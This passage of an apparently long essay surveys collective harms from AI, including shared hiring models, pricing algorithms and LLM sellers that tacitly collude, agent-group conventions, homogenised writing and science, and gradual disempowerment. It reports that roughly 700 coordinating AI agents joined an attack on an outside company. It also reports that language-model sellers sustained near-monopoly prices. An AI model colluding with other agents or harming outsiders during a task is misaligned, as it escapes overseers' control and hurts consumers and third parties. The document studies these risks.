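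They also argue that discrimination is easier to find and correct when all outcomes depend on one ranking. The health-cost algorithm supports this, since one research team traced the harm to a single choice of target, which the manufacturer could change for every customer. But a single ranking helps only if somebody runs the right test. The same algorithm had affected millions of people before any outsider examined it, and the pymetrics models passed an audit that pooled the wrong data.

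Human recruiters also share biases. Hedden and Raghavan cite research in which hiring managers overrated attractive candidates and underrated people with non-native accents. Nobody can retrain thousands of managers at once. Kline's experiment found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7 per cent of positions. Separate human decisions are therefore not a neutral standard, although that experiment gave no sign that the companies kept rejecting the same individuals.

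In principle, a vendor could also combine many models into one and keep the benefit of several opinions. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, this worked better than separate models, but they gave the models independent errors, and the Colombian law test shows how much is lost when errors overlap. The objection they find most persuasive is that if a single model underrates someone and no employer then hires that person, the model never receives the evidence needed to correct the error. With several separate models, one may rate the person highly enough to be hired.

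### Evidence that would decide the matter

Records show who passed a screen, but rarely how the people who failed would have performed. An employer could find out by hiring a small random share of the applicants its model rejects. If they performed as well as the applicants it accepted, the model would be turning away good people. Records from other employers would then show whether the same people were being rejected repeatedly.

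Resolving the dispute over exclusion requires data on unemployment. If Hedden and Raghavan are right, total employment should barely change when the employers in an occupation adopt the same vendor. If the critics are right about lasting exclusion, applicants with low scores should stay out of work longer than similar people did before the change, or than similar people do where employers use different vendors. Both could be true, in which case the harm would lie in who is unemployed and for how long.

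For auditing, it is useful to compare how quickly vendors find and correct a disparity for all their customers with how quickly disparities shrink at employers that rely on recruiters. Vendors hold most of the records required for these tests. Few have shared them with independent researchers as pymetrics did, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider making access compulsory.

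## Many AI systems acting together

Employers that share a hiring model tend to reject the same people, without any interaction between their systems. Pricing software, trading programs and teams of AI agents do interact, and together they can produce outcomes that none would produce alone.

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a book about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.998 times its rival's, to stay just below it. The rival's software charged 1.27 times the first seller's price, perhaps because the rival had no copy and planned to buy one if anybody placed an order. Either rule works well against a competitor with a fixed price, but together they multiplied both prices by about 1.27 with every round of updates, and the book reached $23.7 million before somebody stepped in. Prices rose because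 the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1, so a test of one seller's software could not have revealed the problem.

In their study of this kind of emergence, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out that components that each behave well can still form a system that behaves badly. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, applies the same reasoning to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Even if a developer aligns each system separately, the group may still not act as intended.

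Harmful interactions are more likely when AI systems share information, such as a public list of prices, and when they adapt to one another, so a change in one leads to changes in the rest. They are also more likely when the systems act so fast that many rounds pass before a person notices, and when the systems are tightly coupled, meaning that one system's output feeds straight into the next with no pause or slack to absorb an error. A test of a single system usually leaves out the mutual adaptation, because the simulated environment does not adapt to the system.

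### How pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high

Economists compare prices in such markets with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, no seller can gain by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the firms would charge. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a simulated market with four sellers, where each unit costs 1.00 to make. Each seller earns 0.08 per period at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.20 at the monopoly price of 2.05.

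If all four sellers charge 2.05 and one cuts its price to 1.50, that seller's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and its rivals' profits drop to 0.08. High prices will therefore collapse unless a price cut costs the seller something later. If the rivals respond by returning to the competitive price, the seller earns 0.12 less in each period than it did before the cut, so two such periods more than cancel its one-period gain of 0.14. If the rivals took ten periods to notice, the seller would gain 1.4, and it would take twelve periods of low prices to cancel that. This is why Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, expect software that detects and answers price cuts quickly to make high prices easier to sustain.

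People who secretly agree on such a scheme usually break the law. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether software could arrive at one without any agreement. They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, to run two simulated firms that each chose among 15 prices. Each program kept a table with a value for every price it could set after every pair of prices from the previous period, 3,375 values in all. After each period it updated one of them:

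new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × best value available next period)

Here α is the weight given to new experience, and δ is how much a profit one period later counts compared with the same profit now (0.95 in the main experiment). The programs picked prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest value in the table. They started with no knowledge of the market, could not communicate and had no instruction to cooperate.

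High prices can arise because of the last term. A program that cuts its price earns more immediately, but if its rival then charges less too, the best value available next period is low, which lowers the value of cutting. After enough trials, keeping the price unchanged may have a higher value than cutting it in both programs' tables.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a share of the possible gain:

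profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It ranged from 70 to 90 per cent across the settings they tried. In the version they studied most closely, it was 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

To test whether prices were high only because the programs had learned badly, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. The program that was forced to cut its price ended up worse off more than 95 per cent of the time. When the programs had no memory of past prices, or gave little weight to future profit, the profit gain was small. These results are strong evidence that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

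The programs' learned behaviour was also specific to their partner. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then climbed again in less than a tenth of the original learning time. An inspector who tested one trained program against an unfamiliar rival would at first have seen fairly competitive behaviour.

### Petrol stations in Germany

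Petrol stations in Germany have to disclose their prices, so pricing software can train on that data and track every rival's prices. Such software became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on margins, the difference between what a station charges and what it pays for fuel.

The researchers could not see which stations had bought the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day and faster responses to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four measures shifted within four weeks, and about a fifth of stations met this test. Because adopters might have differed from other stations anyway, the researchers based their estimates on how many stations of the same brand had adopted the software, which depends less on local conditions.

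Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, estimate that margins rose by roughly 15 per cent on average. Stations without a local competitor saw no increase. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with places where none had. This pattern points to weaker competition, because better predictions of demand should have helped stations without competitors too. If a station's margin were 8 cents a litre, a 40 per cent rise would add about €1.60 to the price of filling a 50-litre tank.

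The study does not show how the software worked or whether neighbouring stations used the same product. After all the stations in a market had adopted the software, they became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Software that had learned to punish price cuts would produce this pattern, but so would a fixed rule to match any lower price. Clark and Ershov also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the firms involved.

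### Language models as sellers

Unlike a Q-learning program, which starts with an empty record, a language model has already been trained on text about price wars. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms in a market like Calvano's. In every period, each firm's model received up to 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the competitor being a machine.

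The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and each run lasted 300 periods. Prices ended above the competitive level under both sets. One set included a reminder that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. The other included a repeated instruction not to undermine profitability, and it led to substantially higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A business owner comparing the two sets would have had little reason to expect such a difference.

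Fish and colleagues investigated why by rewinding the simulations and replacing the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. This small effect shows that concern about price wars plays some part. Telling the model that earlier profit was always preferable barely changed the average price, which went from 1.689 to 1.685, although economic theory suggests that sellers who care less about the future should find high prices harder to sustain.

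A repeat of the experiment in February 2026, using GPT-5.2 and the instructions that had produced the higher prices, gave an average price of 1.79. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92, so the problem persisted after two years of progress in language models.

Firms can avoid competing by dividing a market as well as by keeping prices high. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models did this when choosing how much of two products to make. According to Lee's summary, each firm withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply. The firms in these experiments could signal to each other only through their market decisions. Fish and colleagues mention a test by the company Andon Labs in which models had other means of communication and used them to collude.

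### Objections to the simulations

Calvano's programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle at typical settings, or 97 years if prices changed once an hour. Calvano and colleagues replied that profits started to rise long before the programs settled, and that firms could train their software in simulation first. The second reply is only partly convincing, because most of the coordination disappeared when a program met a new rival, and rebuilding it could still take years if prices changed hourly. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms learned much faster, though only in some runs. Language models weaken the objection about speed far more. Most of Lee's markets that settled did so within about 30 periods, which is little more than a day at one price change an hour.

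Some of the high prices in simulations may also come from poor learning. A program that stops experimenting too soon may never discover that a lower price would earn more. According to *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), high prices among programs without memory always disappear in the long run if the programs experiment enough. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites a comparison in which programs that learned only from prices they had charged could stay close to the monopoly level, while programs that also estimated what other prices would have earned charged competitive prices.

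Buyers pay the same high prices whether the cause is poor learning or punishment, but prices sustained by punishment are likely to last longer. A seller has a reason to replace software that overlooks a profitable price cut, but not software that avoids a cut rivals would punish. Calvano's forced price cuts are good evidence of punishment in that experiment. However, the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) found little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

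Critics also point out that most simulations pit an algorithm against a copy of itself, which may make coordination unrealistically easy. The 2021 review *Algorithmic collusion* describes an experiment in which a faster learner exploited a Q-learning program instead of colluding with it. Calvano and colleagues had themselves listed the diversity of algorithms as an open issue.

Lee tested this with inexpensive models from four companies, set to do as little reasoning as possible. Each combination of models ran a four-firm market 20 times for 200 periods. These are some of the averages from the last 50 periods:

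| Models setting the prices | Profit gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT result shows that low profits can occur without healthy competition. In most of those runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, which hurt the sellers as well.

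The mixed markets are hard to predict from the uniform ones. Averaging the uniform results would give 48 per cent for Gemini with DeepSeek and 40 per cent for one model of each kind, but the actual figures were 73 and 2 per cent. With 20 runs per combination, none of these gaps is statistically significant once Lee corrects for seven comparisons, so the study doesn't establish that mixing models raises or lowers prices in general. It does show that using different vendors doesn't guarantee competition, since 19 of the 20 markets shared by Gemini and Claude ended close to monopoly profit.

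Lee also describes an experiment by another team in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Outside enforcement reduced the collusion, but telling the models not to collude did not.

### Who pays when every seller follows its own instructions

If both firms in the experiment by Fish and colleagues charged 1.79 instead of 1.47, buyers would pay 22 per cent more. Under the experiment's demand formula, the share of potential customers who buy nothing would rise from about 6 to 18 per cent, and buyers would lose about 1.4 times as much as the sellers gained. The loss exceeds the gain because some of it falls on people who no longer buy, and sellers receive no money from them.

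A single buyer loses little on each purchase and has no competitive price to compare with the price paid. People who can't easily shop elsewhere, such as drivers in a town with two petrol stations, bear more of the cost as a group. The damage to competition harms society, since buyers in general rely on competition to keep prices down.

Fish and colleagues point out that every merchant in a market could act in good faith, even ask the model first whether it would lead them into collusion, and still contribute to prices that harm consumers. When they put that question to ChatGPT, the answer was no. The seller that keeps prices high does not necessarily earn the most. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to hold prices up but earned less than the Claude or DeepSeek sellers that priced slightly below it. A court that held only the price leader liable could miss the firms that profited most.

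Competition law mostly applies where firms have made an agreement. *Learning to Charge More* notes that coordination without communication is generally lawful, and Clark and Ershov conclude that in most jurisdictions a firm would not break competition law merely by independently adopting pricing software. The legal position differs when competitors share information through a common supplier. By 2023, plaintiffs had filed more than 20 US lawsuits against RealPage, alleging that its software allowed landlords to coordinate on higher rents.

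Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulated copy of its market, which they could not do with a human manager. Their results from pairing algorithms with new partners imply that such a test should include the algorithms of the firm's actual rivals.

### Conventions and biases that belong to the group

Groups of language models can also develop shared habits. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 to 200 agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name, such as a letter of the alphabet, from the same list. Both received a reward if the names matched and a penalty if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds and no information that it belonged to a group, yet whole groups settled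 on a single name.

Some names won much more often than chance would predict, even when single agents had shown no preference between them. A small asymmetry in how agents react to disagreement could be enough to cause this. Suppose 24 agents start evenly split between A and B, and whenever two of them disagree, one switches to the other's name. If A wins 55 per cent of these disagreements, the chance that the whole group ends up with A is

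1 / (1 + (0.45/0.55)¹²) = 92%

With 200 agents it is almost 100 per cent. A tester who asked each agent for its first choice would find no bias.

The researchers then added agents that always used the same alternative name. Once this minority was large enough, the rest of the group adopted that name too. The size needed depended on the model and on the name the group already used. An attacker might therefore be able to change the behaviour of a large group by controlling only some of its members.

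The names in the game meant nothing, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism rather than a harm. The mechanism would matter if agents were agreeing on how to treat people. Darius and colleagues explore a social welfare scenario in which interacting agents develop an implicit form of social scoring.

Coordination among AI agents has already caused harm outside the laboratory. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on an outside company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

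### Speed and tight coupling in the 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9 per cent during the afternoon and recovered most of the loss within the hour. US regulators traced the start to an investment fund whose program was selling $4.1 billion of futures, which are contracts tied to the future level of share prices. The program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

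High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised trading volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, so the fund's program sold faster. The 9 per cent rule would have been cautious if high volume had meant there were many such buyers. An automatic five-second halt in futures trading interrupted the cycle, and prices began to recover.

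Other researchers dispute how much the fund's program contributed. Most of the software involved followed fixed rules, so the crash is weak evidence about systems that learn. It is much better evidence about the effects of speed and of coupling between systems, because the fall was over before most people could have worked out what was happening, and a pause of a few seconds helped to end it.

### From simulation to real deployments

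Researchers who study these risks have to choose between control and realism. In a simulation, they can repeat a market hundreds of times, force a price cut or rewind to an earlier moment, but the market is invented. Field data come from real buyers and sellers, but the German study could not observe the software itself. Darius and colleagues instead write detailed scenarios of future systems, such as an electricity grid run by AI agents, and work out which harmful patterns could arise, including herding by trading agents and tacit collusion. Developers can use these scenarios to find risks they would otherwise miss, but not to estimate how likely those risks are.

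The simulations show most convincingly that high prices can arise without an agreement. Their price and profit figures are much less likely to hold in real markets. In the language-model experiments, prices varied with a sentence in the instructions, the choice of model and the mix of models in the market. Real markets also have new competitors, changing costs and products that differ in many ways. When Calvano and colleagues let one firm enter and leave the market at random, the profit gain fell below 60 per cent. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* cites a study in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to the market.

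Real deployments could also turn out worse than the simulations, since agents may have ways to communicate that the experiments removed. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies that have begun to use generative AI for pricing, though nobody has yet measured how this has affected competition in their markets.

The German study is the best reason to take the simulations seriously, because margins rose in markets where every competitor had adopted the software, as the simulations predict. But it covers one product in one country, where prices are unusually public. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to survey which stations use which pricing software. This would help show whether the effect comes from rivals buying the same product or from different products adapting to each other. If sellers use language models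 to set prices, the survey would also need to record the model version and instructions, because changing either can change the price.

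## Individual gains that add up to societal harm

When pricing software keeps prices high, sellers gain at buyers' expense. The harm from some other uses of AI is less obvious. Each person gains by using a tool, but all of them are worse off because so many people use it.

Suppose 1,000 people can each adopt a tool. An adopter gains 3 and causes a cost of 5, which falls evenly on all 1,000 people, so the adopter's own share of it is only 0.005. If *k* people adopt, each adopter ends up with 3 − 0.005*k* and everyone else with −0.005*k*:

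| Number of adopters | Result for each adopter | Result for each non-adopter | Total for all 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.995 | −0.005 | −2 |
| 300 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −600 |
| 600 | 0 | −3 | −1,200 |
| 1,000 | −2 | none left | −2,000 |

Adopting makes a person 2.995 better off whatever the others do, yet when everyone adopts, each person ends up at −2. Social scientists call this a social dilemma. Even people who understood the whole table would adopt unless a rule, a charge or an agreement changed their choice.

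The harm is also easy to miss. Until 600 people have adopted the tool, its users are better off than if it did not exist, and they can honestly recommend it. Even a randomised trial would mislead researchers. Users and non-users both bear the shared harm, so users do better by 3 at any level of adoption. To detect the harm, researchers would have to compare whole communities with different levels of adoption.

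These numbers are invented, and others would reverse the conclusion: if each adopter gained 6, universal adoption would leave everyone better off by 1. To show that a real tool does this kind of harm, researchers need evidence that its users gain, that its spread causes a shared loss and that the loss is larger than the gain. For writing and science, they have good evidence of the gain, weaker evidence of the shared loss and almost no evidence on which is larger.

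### Better stories that are more alike

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment on writing. In it, 293 people in the UK each wrote an eight-sentence adventure story set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote without help, a second could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered ideas.

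Stories by the five-idea group scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9 per cent higher for usefulness than stories by unaided writers. Usefulness here meant how suitable and publishable a story seemed. The least inventive writers, as measured by a word test beforehand, gained most, while the most inventive gained almost nothing.

To compare the stories' content, the researchers turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how close each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale that ends at 100. Access to one idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five did not produce a larger increase (0.72 points). These effects are statistically clear but modest, at about a tenth of the range among the unaided stories, which was only 8.1 points.

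Doshi and Hauser suggested that writers who see AI-assisted work rated more highly will use AI more, which would reduce variety further. That is an extrapolation, because nobody in the experiment wrote a second story in response to the ratings. The design may also have exaggerated the similarity between stories, because every request for an idea on a given topic sent GPT-4 the same instruction. People who write their own prompts might get more varied ideas. Readers rated the stories one at a time, so the ratings don't measure whether similarity across many stories bothered them.

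Variety also depends on how people divide the work with AI. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on the next, under one of three randomly assigned procedures. In one procedure, the AI supplied the idea, outline, draft and edits, and the student only accepted or rejected them. These stories varied less in genre and content than those of students who took an active part in planning.

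The procedure that reduced variety most did not produce better stories, either. Compared with the group that worked alongside the AI at every stage, the change in quality from the first day to the second was 0.43 points lower on a seven-point scale, and the students finished no sooner and were less satisfied with the process. A writer choosing among the three procedures would therefore have selfish reasons to avoid this one, and individual and collective interests would not conflict. But ChatGPT 3.5 is far weaker than current models. If a newer model wrote better stories without human ideas than with them, those interests could diverge again.

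### Whether different models write alike

Writers who use different models may still get similar ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations. These requests have no wrong answer, so the similarity measured here differs from the shared errors in the earlier evidence on hiring. The researchers collected 50 answers to each request from each model and measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings, where 1 is the maximum. Among the 25 models they studied most closely, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

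Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that the measure exaggerates the effect, much as three of them had argued about emergent abilities. Jiang's team had compared its scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are close to 0.1. But any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8 even when the two answers gave different ideas in response to the same request. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Nobody put the same requests to people, so it is still unclear whether models' answers are more alike than those of human writers.

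The critics also repeated the original study's best-known test, asking 15 newer models for a metaphor about time. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers. Two people who each received one of these answers at random would both get a river about 65 per cent of the time (0.805²). However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and the answers also contained 36 less common comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so a user who wants an unusual answer can often get one, but most users have no way of knowing that others received the same metaphor.

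### Faster careers and fewer topics in science

The largest study of this tension, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), covers 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI as a research method and found 310,957, or 0.75 per cent of the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders after an average of 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 for those who did not.

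The researchers then measured how much ground the two kinds of paper cover. They placed each paper in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and drew batches of AI papers and of other papers. For each batch, they calculated

knowledge extent = distance from the batch's centre to its farthest paper

The typical extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were working on the same popular problem without building on each other's results. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plentiful data and had almost no connection with a topic's popularity or funding.

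The 4.63 per cent is the difference between two kinds of paper, so it does not mean that science as a whole has shrunk by that amount. Adding narrowly focused papers to a field does not reduce the range of topics that the other papers cover. Topics disappear only if scientists abandon them, or never take them up, because AI-based work is better for their careers. Scientists have that incentive, but the study didn't track which topics lost researchers. AI papers made up less than 1 per cent of the total, so any such loss over the whole period must have been small, though their share is rising fast.

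It is also uncertain how much of the career advantage comes from AI, because more ambitious or better-funded scientists may be quicker to adopt it. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they could not fully establish causation. Much of the AI in their data consists of older methods for classifying data and recognising images, and their results for language models are preliminary.

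*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) examined 227 million works from 46 fields and likewise found that AI-based research was concentrated in fewer topics. It attracted more citations, but in most fields journals also retracted it more often. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) cites evidence that AI-assisted applications for research funding from the US National Institutes of Health were more likely to succeed but less distinctive. This would closely fit the adoption example, since each applicant gains while the funder gets a more uniform set of projects.

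However, the main result of Ding and colleagues was that, in a sample of more than a million papers, those that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, measured by combining novelty with citations. Both findings can be true, because each AI paper may join ideas that rarely appear together while AI papers as a group concentrate on the same problems. The creativity scores may also partly reflect fashion, because AI papers attract extra citations that Castro-Torres and colleagues consider unwarranted.

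The narrowing may not last. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes theoretical models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes well-understood questions easier to work on, so scientists choose safer projects, but more capable AI leads them to choose more novel ones. If the models are right, Hao's data, which mostly cover older methods, would be a poor guide to how current AI affects science.

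The evidence for society as a whole is therefore thin. The writing experiments involved a few hundred people doing a short exercise. The studies of science cover millions of papers, but they compare AI-based work with other work done at the same time. None of this research compares a scientific field or a country's literature with what it would have been without AI, or estimates the value of the lost variety so that it can be weighed against the better stories and faster careers.

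### Harm to many people and harm to an institution

In the adoption example, the total loss of 2,000 is the sum of 1,000 individual losses of 2. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argues in *Beyond the individual* (2021) that some harm is not a sum of individual losses. She distinguishes societal harm, which damages an interest that belongs to society at large, from individual harm and from collective harm, which is the sum of similar harms to the members of a group.

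Smuha's first example is a facial recognition system that often misidentifies people of colour. Each person it misidentifies suffers individual harm, and together they suffer collective harm. The system also harms society, because everyone, including people whose faces it never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally. Another example is a public authority whose officials rely on an AI system they cannot assess. A person who receives an unlawful decision suffers individual harm, but the damage to the rule of law also affects people who never deal with that authority.

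Societal harm is easiest to distinguish from the sum of individual harms when no individual has yet been harmed. Suppose a benefits office uses a model whose decisions have all been correct so far, but officials can no longer explain them or check whether they are lawful. No claimant has lost anything, but the office has lost its ability to notice and correct an unlawful decision. That loss may matter only because it puts individuals at risk of future harm, but nobody can say today who those individuals will be, and most legal remedies depend on knowing.

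*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sets out four criteria for systemic risk. One is harm that exceeds the sum of individual effects. The others are large scale, possible irreversibility, and connections through which a local failure can spread. The paper criticises the EU's AI Act for tying systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. In the adoption example, the shared harm depends on how many people use the tool, not on how advanced it is. A modest model in every benefits office could do more of this harm than a much stronger one with few users.

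### Why courts need a victim

European law deals with harm from AI largely by letting individuals sue. According to Smuha, they can usually do so only if someone has infringed their own rights or otherwise caused them harm they can demonstrate. Smuha gives three reasons why this works badly for societal harm.

People often don't know that an AI system affected them, let alone how, which Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem. Even if they know, their loss may be too small to be worth a lawsuit, which is the threshold problem. If a practice costs a million people €5 each and a case costs €2,000 to bring, none of them has a financial reason to sue, even though together they lose €5 million. The egocentrism problem arises when people consent to a practice because they benefit from it, although it also affects others. Someone who hands over personal data for a free service may help a political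 campaign manipulate voters who never consented.

Joint lawsuits reduce the threshold problem because thousands of people can share the cost. The applicants suing Workday can combine their claims because each was rejected for jobs. But if scientists gradually stopped asking questions for which data are scarce, no individual would have a claim to add.

Causation is another obstacle, because societal harm often appears years after the practices that caused it and usually results from the actions of many organisations. When everyone in the example has adopted the tool, each person loses 5, but no single adopter has caused any one person to lose more than 0.005. A court looking for a responsible defendant would find 1,000 adopters who each contributed very little to that loss.

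Courts have occasionally got around this. Smuha cites the Dutch *Urgenda* case of 2019, in which individual human rights were grounds for action on climate change, but notes that such cases typically still require proof of individual harm. Environmental law offers a more general model because pollution is also slow, cumulative and caused by many actors. EU law requires an assessment of environmental effects before large projects go ahead, provides for a public agency to monitor the environment, and lets people obtain information and challenge certain public decisions without showing that they were harmed themselves.

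Smuha proposes similar arrangements for AI. A monitoring agency would be especially useful for social dilemmas, since it could compare places where AI use is common with places where it is rare, a comparison that users and companies have little reason to make. Its work would be harder than an environmental agency's, because an oil spill is much easier to measure than a weakening of the rule of law.

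### From small harms to catastrophe

Some researchers argue that gradual changes to shared institutions could end in catastrophe even if no AI system fails dramatically and nobody uses one maliciously. Their argument builds partly on *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a 2019 article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. The article adds structural risk to the usual categories of accidents and misuse, which direct attention to the last machine or person in a chain of causes. Structural risk arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Before the First World War, railways let armies mobilise so fast that governments feared moving second, although the trains worked as intended. AI that made it easier to find an enemy's nuclear weapons could similarly make both sides readier to strike first in a crisis.

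Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of Hacker's co-authors, developed the idea of accumulative risk. In the scenario that Jedlička (2026) summarises in *Why do we need social singularity?*, AI contributes to manipulation, security threats, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. None of these alone destroys a society, but together they weaken the systems it depends on until a sequence of events causes a collapse. An electricity grid with 15 per cent spare capacity can survive the loss of a plant that supplies 10 per cent of the power. If years of small savings reduce the spare capacity to 8 per cent, the same loss causes a blackout.

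*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this type of risk as unintended and not caused by any single AI system. It concludes that much of the risk would have to be managed in society, where people use AI, rather than by the developer. The scenario's weak point is its assumption that damage accumulates. A society may recover between disturbances, or come out of one better prepared for the next, as banks did after 2008, when regulators made them hold more capital.

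### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The most detailed argument of this kind is by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It does not require any AI system to seek power or disobey its instructions. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently produce much of what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them this way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because all three need human work and thought.
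3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. A loss of influence over one system weakens people's hold on the others.
6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect decisions, and the loss is permanent.

The second step relies on the fact that companies need people both to make things and to buy them. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and workers have received around 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Governments also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. An idea that ruined everyone who held it used to die out with them, but AI systems could go on producing and spreading it.

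Competition is thought to drive the replacement of people by AI. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision may lose business to one that does not, and a state that keeps people in charge of its defences may fall behind a rival. As in the adoption example, each can foresee the outcome and still have good reason to go along. People also have less reason to spend years learning a skill if they expect AI to take it over, which makes their replacement more likely.

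Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another can shift the problem instead of solving it. If voters taxed AI companies and had the government distribute the money, for example, the problem would move to the state. A government that depends on taxes from workers has to keep them productive and reasonably content. If it paid everyone's income from AI profits instead, it would have power over people and need little from them in return. Companies could also use their new wealth to influence the government before it acts, much as tobacco firms used theirs to shape policy and public attitudes.

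### Whether people would lose control

Little direct evidence supports the claim that people lose their influence once their work is no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues point out that no economy or state has ever been able to do without human labour. Their closest comparison is the rentier state, which relies on income such as oil revenue and so can ignore its citizens.

That comparison is evidence of a tendency, not of an inevitable result. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a stable democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway and its pensioners still depend on a state staffed by people, who would object if the government cancelled an election. The comparison therefore doesn't show what would happen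 if AI also did the work of the police, the army and the civil service.

Human adaptation may also slow the harm. After earlier waves of automation, people moved into new kinds of work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this happened because each machine took over a narrow range of tasks, whereas AI may come to do nearly all mental work. Even then, people could live on income from shares or public funds. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could leave people wealthy for a long time while their share of economic decisions shrank. They call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. How much time people would have to adjust is also disputed. Those who see AI as a "normal technology" expect its adoption to take decades.

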